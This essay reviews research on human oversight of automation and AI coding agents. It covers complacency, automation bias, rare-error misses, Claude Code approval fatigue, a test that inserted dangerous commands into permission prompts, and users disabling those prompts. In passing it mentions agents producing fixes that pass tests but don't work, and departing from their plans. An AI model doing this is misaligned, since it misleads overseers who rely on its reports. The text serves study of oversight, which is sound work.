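*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) reports an experiment in which 16 volunteers supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. The autopilot chose a dangerous path 40% of the time in one session and 7% in the other. About every two minutes, a prompt asked the volunteers where their attention was and how much they trusted the system. They trusted the less reliable autopilot less, but their minds wandered to unrelated matters about as often with either one. Across both sessions,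 the share of answers reporting such thoughts rose from 30% in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten.

Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect of reliability, but the result does suggest that making people distrust a system is a poor way to keep their attention on it. Attention also doesn't guarantee awareness. A clerk could read every line of the agent's work closely and still misread it because she believed the agent was following the firm's old matching rules.

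An overseer can learn what an AI agent has done from its log, but only if she opens it, finds the lines that matter and understands them. Firms that keep complete logs can easily assume that their overseers know what the logs contain.

### Taking over after a failure

Endsley and Kiris tested the link between awareness and recovery in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that offers advice based on stored knowledge, and varied how much control each person kept. When the system failed, participants had to make the decisions themselves. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Intermediate levels of automation preserved awareness and recovery better than high ones.

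Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route has to work out why one is better than another, but can watch a program choose without doing so. Unlike the loss of skill through lack of practice, this shift can happen within a single session. It also differs from distraction, because participants had no other task and their workload did not vary with the level of automation, at least as Onnasch and colleagues later coded the results.

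The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Combining them was useful because individual experiments disagreed, including Endsley's own. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber used a fast-changing control task and found that higher degrees of automation tended to go with better situation awareness and a higher workload.

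For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by each outcome, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each outcome's ranking matched the automation ranking. Tau ranges from −1, when the outcome fell at every step up in automation, to +1, when it rose at every step.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau as automation rises |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
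| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. Tau measures how consistently an outcome moved in one direction, not the size of the change, so a tau of −0.34 could come from delays of half a second or half a minute. The fall in workload narrowly missed statistical significance. Situation awareness fell with automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

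The awareness result is also partly circular, because Onnasch and colleagues counted certain errors, such as following the automation's wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness. In experiments scored that way, people with low awareness handle failures badly partly by definition.

The most relevant result for agents comes from six experiments that moved from automation that analyses information to automation that chooses an action. Tau was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it failed. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, since choosing is the active part of many tasks, and an agent takes over the choosing almost by definition. But the −0.90 is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure.

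### The dispute over realistic work

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the other four, which tested military personnel, air traffic controllers and airline pilots, and found little sign of the trade-off. The experiment with controllers showed no effect of automation on any outcome. The pilots performed better with more automation, while one of the military groups performed worse even when the automation was working.

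Jamieson and Skraaning added an early result of their own. Licensed nuclear power plant operators worked through complex scenarios in a full simulator, with four levels of automation for their procedures. More automation made no difference to routine performance or workload, and awareness improved. They conclude that the model may describe tasks a student can learn in a few hours, but that its use in designing complex workplaces is not yet justified. They also doubt that real automation fits on a single scale. Several airlines gave up fixed levels of automation because pilots combine autopilot features in ways that no simple ranking captures. Someone who lets an agent post refunds freely but not open new accounts is also mixing levels of automation.

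Their criticism is a strong argument against applying the laboratory results directly to a control room or an office, but it is weaker evidence that the trade-off disappears there. Of the five experiments they list, only the one with air traffic controllers has a score for performance after the automation failed, and the nuclear experiment has none. Four or five studies that show no trade-off are reassuring only if they measured performance after a failure. Wickens, who worked on the meta-analysis, and colleagues have since replied that the nuclear experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect.

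The 2025 air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues used a large sample, though again of students. Students with the higher degree of automation took an average of 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the automation missed, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of those conflicts they resolved. The presentation by SA Technologies divides the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting a failure and understanding the state of the system. A delay without extra misses would fit slower detection, slower understanding or both. Twelve seconds could matter a great deal to a controller, but would not matter to the clerk.

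Participants' workload and trust also predicted their performance. When participants rated their workload one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, their odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. When their trust rose by a point, the odds improved by a factor of 1.36. Perhaps people who had learned what the automation could do both trusted it more and knew where to look. An earlier experiment by the same group found that rising trust slowed people down, but the new one did not reproduce that result. So neither study supports a simple rule that more trust makes people worse overseers.

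### Developers and their agents

Software developers are the best-documented overseers of AI agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers experienced with agents, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers put much of their effort in before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, drafted plans with it and split large jobs into small ones. Hardly any of them watched the agent work, and most never chose to read its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was reasonable because the tasks were small and quick, which left little to watch.

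Afterwards, many developers inferred what the agent had done instead of checking directly. Some treated the plan as an accurate account of the work. One of them explained, "I don't care what it does in between." Others relied on passing tests or skimmed a summary of the changes. A developer who relies on the plan knows what the agent was supposed to change and assumes that it did so. If the agent departs from the plan, the developer can be wrong at all three levels of situation awareness while feeling well informed.

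The developers had trouble when they had to take over. One described their understanding of agent-written code as "very surface level" and spent a good while working out how to change a font size. Another tried to correct an agent that had gone wrong, but it did not get back on track, so they had to stop it and start again. These are accounts of being out of the loop, though the interviews did not test anyone's awareness or count the errors that got through.

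Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these developers oversee agents through practical shortcuts and that exhaustive awareness, the usual ideal, was never available to them, so designers should find out which shortcuts are safe. That seems right but incomplete, because a developer who skims the changes and finds nothing wrong learns little about whether skimming works. One reason for concern is that in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of ten experienced developers, the types of user who most often asked the agent to verify its own work spent the least time testing it themselves on the command line.

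*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compares degrees of automation more directly. In its experiment, 20 students spent 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot, which suggested code and answered questions, and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that could edit files and run programs on its own. The tasks were ones that existing agents had failed to solve alone. Students solved 60% of them with the agent and 25% with Copilot, and reported a lower cognitive load with the agent. Successful tasks took an average of 12.5 minutes of their time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. The total time was about the same with either tool, so students were free for roughly a quarter of an hour while the agent worked, and one complained of "just kind of sitting there".

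Some students asked the agent what it had done, which is the first question of situation awareness. One asked which folder the changes were in, and another asked whether the agent had deleted most of the functions in a file. Of the students, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.07). These are opinions, since Chen and colleagues did not test anyone's understanding of the code. All the students were new to agents, so some of the difficulty may have worn off with practice.

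The agent's success benefits the finished work, as in the first row of the meta-analysis. The experiment has no equivalent of the second row, because nobody took the agent away to see how the students coped. One participant said that Copilot's bad code and errors were what helped them understand the changes, which suggests what students might have lost with the agent. Agents have improved a great deal since the experiment in spring 2025, so their users have fewer errors to learn from.

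### Long traces, speed and parallel agents

An agent's trace is the record of its steps. Mitchell and colleagues point out that following a trace properly means keeping up with the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks, the values it gives them, its changes of plan and its exchanges with other parts of the system. This material is spread across components that may change or disappear while the agent runs. The trace probably includes the change that matters, but the overseer may never see it, in which case she has lost situation awareness at the first level.

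An overseer's understanding falls out of date when an agent acts faster than she can follow. Suppose an agent takes an action every ten seconds and she needs 30 seconds to understand each one. After ten minutes, the agent has taken 60 actions and she has understood 20, so her picture of the situation is six minutes and 40 seconds old. If she divides her time equally between two such agents, she has understood only ten of each agent's actions, and her picture of both is more than eight minutes old. Corrections add to the backlog. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after asking an agent to fix something, they had to review all the code again because the agent might have changed other parts.

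An overseer can avoid following every action by watching a few good cues, as a pilot watches height, speed and heading. Such cues are harder to choose for an AI agent because, while an aircraft always has a height, an agent that chooses its own method may change what there is to measure. For example, it may reconcile the accounts tonight in a way that makes yesterday's most useful figure meaningless.

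Agents are hardest to predict when they run side by side. If one agent corrects refunds while another decides which customers to chase for payment, the second agent's decision depends on whether the first has reached that customer yet. An overseer who understands each agent separately can therefore still fail to predict what the pair will do. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents working together can also fail because one does not pass on information or ask for it. Even a single agent may be inconsistent over a long job. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had seen agents make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently in another part of the project.

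### Knowing the log but not the next step

Suppose an overseer has read last night's log and remembers every step: the agent opened the bank's file, matched 300 payments, posted 12 refunds and checked that the totals agreed. But she has no idea what it will do with the next refund. Does she have situation awareness?

She clearly has the first level. A researcher who froze the task and asked only about past events would give her a perfect score, which is a good reason to ask about the future too. Whether she has the second level depends on why she cannot predict. If she hasn't noticed that the 12 refunds raised the balances, she lacks the second level, like the crew at Strasbourg, who may have had the right number in front of them but misunderstood what it meant. Under Gouraud and colleagues' definition, losing the third level alone puts her out of the loop.

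That verdict could be too harsh, because agents are unpredictable. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent sometimes follows its instructions and sometimes goes off on a tangent. If awareness required predicting the exact next action, hardly any overseer would have it. A more useful standard is whether an overseer can tell an expected action from a surprising one. She doesn't need to know which account the agent will open next, but she should know that it has no reason to touch the payroll, and that a refund must never increase what a customer owes. If every possible next step seems equally plausible to her, she has no grounds for stopping the agent before it acts.

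Experienced users more often know how an agent generally behaves but not what it has done recently. One developer had a sense of what the agent nearly always got right and what it tended to get wrong. Such knowledge helps a user predict the agent's behaviour and decide where to look, but she still needs some of the log to find out what it did last night.

### When tests can replace awareness

For some work, nobody needs to know how the machine got its result. If an agent sorts a list of customers by name, a short program can confirm that the names are in order and none is missing. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study would extend this to whole programs. If people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the product should do, they could treat the code as a black box and let AI rewrite it whenever the requirements changed.

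The argument is sound, but its condition is demanding. The same developer said people must review the test cases and take full responsibility for them. As with any well-designed check, somebody still has to understand the work, but they can do that thinking in advance. This can be well worth the effort, because a test written once will work every night. However, research that Dhanorkar and colleagues cite has also found agent-written fixes that pass their tests and still don't work, so a set of tests that looks complete may not be.

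Tests on the outcome also miss the agent's other actions. The balances may be correct even though the agent copied customer records to an outside service, and checking the accounts would not reveal this. Testing after the reminders have gone out is also too late to stop them. Full testing is therefore better suited to work that can be kept isolated until it passes, as code often can, than to work that affects other people as it happens.

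Some people need to understand an agent's work for reasons other than catching errors. One developer read and approved every line of code the agent wrote because colleagues would ask in meetings how the code worked and base their own decisions on the answer.

Even a perfect test only detects a failure. If the refund totals differ at nine in the morning, the clerk has to find out which balances are wrong, whether anyone has acted on them and whether she can safely run the agent again that night. She has to do this without the system that normally does the work. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, low awareness slowed people in the same position.

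## Complacency and automation bias: why people check less

A clerk can compare an AI agent's refund total with the bank's in a few minutes, but she may stop doing so after a year in which the two always matched. Researchers use two terms for this kind of lapse. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its risk warrants, usually because it has worked well. Automation bias means relying on an automated system's output, or on the lack of an alert, instead of consulting other available evidence.

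Complacency means monitoring too little, while automation bias means relying too much on the system's recommendation when making a decision. A clerk who checks the agent's work once a week, when the risk calls for a daily check, is complacent even if the agent makes no mistakes that week. A colleague who reads every entry can still show automation bias. For example, she might close a customer's account for non-payment because the agent recommended it, even though the bank's file on her other screen shows that the customer has paid.

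Researchers call that a commission error, which means acting on a wrong output without checking it or despite evidence against it. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, the firm might have the agent flag unusual postings. On the night it misreads the refunds, it flags nothing, and the clerk assumes from the empty list that all is well and never opens the bank's totals. Complacency and automation bias overlap here, because she checked too little and relied on the empty list instead of the bank's figures.

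### How much monitoring is enough

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, found that most definitions of complacency have three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. The last element is a problem because complacency can't explain a failure if the failure is part of its definition. It also means that a clerk who never checks anything doesn't count as complacent until the agent makes a mistake. Some researchers therefore compare how often people check with how often they should, regardless of the outcome. This makes more sense, but it requires working out how often people should check.

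Merritt and colleagues conclude that complacency is mainly a matter of where people direct their attention. In eye-tracking studies, people who missed the automation's errors had looked at its display less than people who caught them. Other researchers moved the display to the centre of the screen, but that did not eliminate complacency. People seem to turn their attention to the tasks they still do by hand, wherever the display is.

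Complacency does not require much trust. People are more likely to skip checking an agent's work when they trust it, but a clerk with three other deadlines may also skip checking the work of an agent she distrusts.

### Experiments in flight simulators

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability either stayed constant, at a low or high level, or switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures when its reliability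 was constant than when it switched.

When people only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other work, which the accounts clerk always has. The sessions lasted half an hour, about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could keep watch, so the result does not show that people can monitor well all day if nobody disturbs them.

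The experiment is often cited as evidence that reliable machines make people complacent, but people also did worse with routines whose reliability was constantly low, so steady performance may matter as well as good performance. Another experiment that Merritt and colleagues describe supports the usual interpretation better, because people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

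Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known test of automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

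Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in an average of 3.92 of six cases (65%), although they could have seen the mistake by glancing at an instrument they knew to be accurate. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

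Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gained more from its correct prompts than they lost through its errors. A firm that looked only at total performance would be right to buy the aid, but would not notice that its staff now missed more of the events that the aid failed to announce.

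Cognitive load does not explain the result very well. Students with the aid did not find the experiment easier or follow the target significantly better, so the aid does not seem to have freed much attention. Students who felt they could leave responsibility for the gauges and the map to the aid made more errors of both kinds. Skitka compares this to social loafing, where people tend to put in less effort when they share a task.

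In a follow-up with 144 students, pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring made about as many errors as students working alone. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the average number of commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors. This difference makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives a person something to be suspicious of.

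Professional pilots have more reason to be careful than students pressing buttons for course credit, but they made the same kind of mistake in a simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The researchers reminded them that an engine fire would show up on five indicators besides the warning message. When the system displayed a false fire warning during the flight, almost all of them shut down the engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

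A pilot who thinks an engine is on fire may have good reason to act quickly, so the mistake could partly reflect urgency. Automation bias is also easier to identify in these experiments than in an office, because the students knew their gauges were right. A clerk who finds that the agent and the bank's file disagree may not know which is wrong. If she investigates and then believes the agent, she may be mistaken without being biased.

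### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A person who oversees a good agent seldom has errors to find, and people search less well for things they seldom find. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), using a task somewhat like screening baggage at an airport. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did.

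People may miss rare targets because they give up each search sooner when they keep finding nothing. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected instead that people often see the target, but only after their finger has started to press "absent". They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds, and gave half of them a key that reversed their previous answer. Those with the key missed far fewer of the rare targets. At an approval prompt, a developer who realises a second too late that a command was dangerous may be unable to take the approval back.

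Pressing a key too quickly cannot explain every miss. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, keeping cancer rare, at about 1% of cases. Six of the hospital's radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed fewer of these cancers than were missed in normal screening.

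| Experiment | Missed when half the cases had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 7% | 30% (1 in 100) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no correction key | 10% | 31% (1 in 50) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, with correction key | 4% | 10% (1 in 50) |
| Evans and colleagues | 12% | 30% (about 1 in 100) |

The radiologists knew the lab session was an experiment, so rarity was not the only difference between the two settings. But they would presumably take more care when they believed the patients were real, and that is when they missed more cancers.

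*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, provides the most complete evidence on what changes when targets are rare. People had to be surer before they would report a target. The shift was large, averaging 1.8 standard deviations, although smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias. People did not reliably get worse at telling targets from non-targets. If the same is true of overseers, a clerk may be able to recognise a misread refund and still approve one that looks odd, because odd-looking entries have always turned out to be fine.

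The shift was larger in experiments that told people after each answer whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues therefore think laboratory results may exaggerate the effect in jobs where people get little immediate feedback. The clerk has such a job, since nobody confirms each morning that she was right to approve the accounts. But Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found nearly the same miss rate as Wolfe and colleagues. Mind wandering may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) blame it for most of the misses in their experiment with 60 people.

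People can also miss a rare kind of error while still catching common ones. Mitroff and Biggs analysed a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An overseer might likewise keep catching the duplicate payments an agent makes every week, but overlook a refund it misreads once a year.

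All these experiments used pictures, and looking for a hammer is different from judging whether a ledger entry makes sense. But together with the flight simulator results, they suggest why a more reliable agent can make each remaining error harder to catch. The overseer expects to find no errors and has learned that her time is better spent elsewhere. The remaining errors may also be subtler, if the agent's developers fixed the obvious ones first.

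A more reliable agent can still reduce the number of errors that reach customers, even if its overseer catches a smaller share of them. Suppose an agent makes errors in 500 of 10,000 jobs and its overseer catches 90% of them, so 50 get through. A new version makes errors in only 50 jobs, but the overseer now catches half of them, so 25 get through. The agent makes a tenth as many errors, but the number that reach customers only halves. If the overseer stopped catching errors altogether, all 50 would get through, as many as before.

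### When checking less is reasonable

Someone who checks a good agent less often may be using her time well. That depends on the cost of a check (c), the chance that the work contains an error (p), the share of errors that a check catches, or detection rate (d), and the loss that a caught error would otherwise have caused (L). Every check incurs the cost c, but it prevents a loss only when there is an error and she catches it, so the average saving is p × d × L. A check is worthwhile when c is less than that.

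Suppose a check takes $2 worth of a reviewer's time, one job in 200 contains an error (p = 0.5%), and she catches half of the errors (d = 0.5). If an error costs $500, the check saves an average of 0.005 × 0.5 × $500 = $1.25, which is less than it costs. If an error costs $5,000, the check saves an average of $12.50. The check breaks even when an error costs $800.

Under the rule, complacency depends on whether skipping a check was a sensible choice, not on whether an error followed. A clerk can sensibly skip the check on the $500 job even if it contains an error, but she is complacent if she skips it on the $5,000 job, even if nothing goes wrong. She could also monitor too much, by spending her mornings on $500 jobs and never getting to the others.

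She has to estimate these quantities, and she can easily get them wrong. She learns how often the agent makes errors mainly from the errors she notices. If she catches half of them, an error rate of 0.5% will look like 0.25%. When an error would lose $1,000, a check saves $2.50 on average, but she estimates $1.25, so she stops checking. After that she notices even fewer errors, and her estimate falls further.

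A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even if she could recognise every error, an agent that goes wrong on 0.5% of nights would have a 61% chance of an error-free run of 100 nights. One that went wrong four times as often would still have a 13% chance. And the record is little guide to tomorrow if the developer has just updated the model or the bank has changed its file format.

Losses are just as hard to judge. The clerk may think a misread refund takes five minutes to correct, and forget about the reminders that went out and the sales figures that included it. Her experience can mislead her too. Suppose 99 errors in 100 cost nothing and the other costs $500,000. The average loss is $5,000 per error, so the check is worth making, but someone who has seen ten errors will probably have seen only harmless ones.

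Even a correct calculation of whether to check can leave out the costs to other people. If an error costs $5,000 in all but the firm bears only $400 of it, checking saves the firm $1 and costs it $2. The firm therefore saves money by skipping the check, and customers pay the other $4,600 whenever an error slips through. The same can happen inside a firm, when a manager rewards the clerk for speed and another department has to deal with the complaints.

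Tiredness or habit can also lower the detection rate. If it falls from 50% to 5%, the check on the $5,000 job saves only $1.25, and by the rule she should stop making it. Careless checking can make skipping the check look reasonable, although checking properly would be better.

### Approval prompts in Claude Code

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user's permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these prompts. It described the result as approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

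A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and a careful person would approve nearly all of those. It also points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do read some of what it asks them. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a routine command, such as listing the files in a folder. Someone might reject a plan because she prefers another method.

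A better test is to insert a command nobody should approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline fits approval fatigue, the rare-target effect or both. A tester who has approved 50 harmless commands is practised at pressing "approve" and has learned to expect more harmless commands. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people and do not track anyone's decline over a session. Even among testers who saw the command early, before they had answered many prompts, about 83% approved it, so fatigue built up during the session cannot be the main reason testers approved it.

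Some testers may not have understood the command. Others may have seen no need for caution because they were working in an environment set up for the study, where none of their own code was at risk. The testers knew that Anthropic was evaluating them but not that it was interested in their approvals. Developers might well check a command more carefully if it could delete their own work. The study is therefore good evidence that an approval prompt can fail badly as a safeguard, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects.

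Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and it published the test to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with an automated check. This change lets the agent work for longer without interruption. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Given its commercial interest, Anthropic had little reason to design a test that shows human reviewers at their best.

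Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of these rules either allowed any command or were broad enough to have the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Avoiding prompts may be reasonable for someone experimenting in an isolated copy of a project, where little can go wrong. But a broad rule also applies to every later command, including ones whose risks the user never considered when writing it.

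### Approving more and interrupting more

Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use agents is more encouraging. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions of experience. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work), compared with about 5% for new users.

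Anthropic thinks that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop the agent. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. If experience only made people complacent, we would expect them to interrupt less. Their new approach may well be better, because someone who no longer has to answer dozens of routine prompts can pay attention to whether the agent is solving the right problem, and may know from experience which signs of trouble to look for.

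However, some of the increase in interruptions may follow from the increase in automatic approval. A user who answers every prompt can stop the agent by rejecting one, while a user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt it. The two groups might therefore object equally often, but in different ways. They may also be different kinds of people, since those who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

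An interruption does not always mean that the user caught an error. Users interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%. Others had enough help to carry on alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. The figures do not measure how many errors either group missed, which we would need to know to tell complacency from skill.

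Whether it is complacent to approve an agent's actions automatically and rely on interrupting it probably depends on the kind of error. This can be good supervision when an agent has misunderstood a task, because it may spend several minutes building the wrong thing, which gives an attentive user time to notice and stop it. But deleting a production database can take a single command, and the data may be gone before the user interrupts. Interrupting also works only if the user is watching, and hardly any of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed watched their agents work.

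Complex tasks seem to get less oversight than simple ones. Among agents that developers built on Anthropic's public interface, 87% of actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks are not always risky, and few people would want to approve every step of writing a compiler. But Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and users who no longer see approval prompts have to remember to do this themselves.

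## Why a check can be made and still miss the error

Suppose the clerk's manager tells her to take more care with the agent's accounts. The next morning she spends an hour adding up the entries in 20 of them, finds that every balance matches, and feels sure of the result. But the agent has entered the refunds with the wrong sign, so each balance is the correct sum of some wrong entries, and the reminders still go out. It would be unfair to call her complacent after an hour's work, but adding up the entries could not have shown her the error.

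*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight that are easy to confuse in a case like this. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to evaluate it, such as reading code, running tests or asking the agent questions. Effective oversight is whether they find the error and fix it. The clerk believed the check had been careful and successful, and visibly did a lot of checking, but neither found nor fixed the error.

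A firm can ask its staff how sure they are and log how many accounts they opened, but it seldom learns how many errors they missed, because an error that nobody finds leaves no record. It is therefore tempting to judge oversight by confidence and activity. To test how well these measures reflect effective oversight, researchers have to plant errors and see who catches them.

### Silent errors

A silent error triggers no warning and passes the checks provided, whereas a crash or a failed test is visible. The same mistake can be silent or visible, depending on the checks. The clerk's misread refunds are silent only because no automatic check compares them with the bank's refund total.

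A silent error can be large and obvious. One line in the agent's log might show a £40 refund increasing what a customer owes. Anyone who read that line would see the mistake, but nothing prompts the person overseeing the agent to read it.

Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, and several described waiting for a sign of trouble before they checked the AI's work. One said they did not go through much of what an agent was doing "unless it is not working". Another started checking properly only after an AI cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". Some had decided that a task was not worth checking, but others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking.

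### An experiment with planted errors

The experiment had 36 participants aged 19 to 35, most of them intermediate Python programmers. Each had six short tasks and a coding agent that wrote its code straight into the file. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the study's automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. In the remaining two it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

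Participants had to pass the automatic checks before handing in their work. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the work met every requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They completed two rounds of three tasks, with one of each kind per round, and saw their first-round results before starting the second.

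One participant did nothing on the last silent-defect task, which left 71 cases. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues used the logs, messages and test code to trace how far each participant got.

| How far participants got | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) | All 71 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a check beyond the required one | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Aimed a check at a risk relevant to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
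| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, at least one of them by reading and editing the code directly.

The other 43 cases failed at different points. In six, participants relied on the required checks alone. In 23, they added a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. In five, they tested for a plausible problem that was not the one in the code. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. In the last four, they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

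In 29 of the 43 failures, about two thirds, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. Repeating the same checks would not have helped, because an example that passed once would pass again. Whether a check is general or relevant is partly a matter of judgment, though. A second researcher who independently coded a sample of the participants' messages agreed with the first 75% of the time.

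### The refund that should cancel a charge

One task was similar to the clerk's problem. Participants asked the agent for code to total a member's charges by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored both refunds and cancelled charges.

Rerunning the supplied example doesn't reveal the error. A more careful participant might try an approved charge of £40 and a cancelled charge of £25, for which the code correctly gives a total of £40. This is a sensible test of a real requirement, but it only covers the part of the code that works. If an approved charge of £40 is followed by a £40 refund, the total should be zero. The code still gives £40, so the defect is obvious to anyone who knows the correct answer.

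The clerk could do the same with a test customer. Her agent adds refunds instead of ignoring them, so the balance would be £80. The test would take her a minute, compared with the hour she spent adding up 20 accounts, but she would have to realise that refunds could go wrong.

Nine of the 12 participants who had the billing task with a silent defect fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed the defect in a room-booking task, where the agent's code had to merge overlapping classes. The code also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at ten and one starting at ten, which do not overlap. Perhaps people are more likely to think of refunds when checking bills than of back-to-back classes when checking bookings.

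Participants rated their confidence in the second task at 4.08 out of 5 on average, nearly as high as the 4.50 they gave for billing. A reviewer's detection rate depends heavily on the kind of error, so a firm that measures how well its staff catch duplicate payments may learn very little about how well they would catch a misread refund.

### Feeling sure and looking busy

In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.30 for defects they fixed, only slightly higher than the 4.12 for defects they missed. Seeing their results did not noticeably improve their calibration in the second round. A manager who accepted work whenever the reviewer felt confident would have accepted most of the faulty code.

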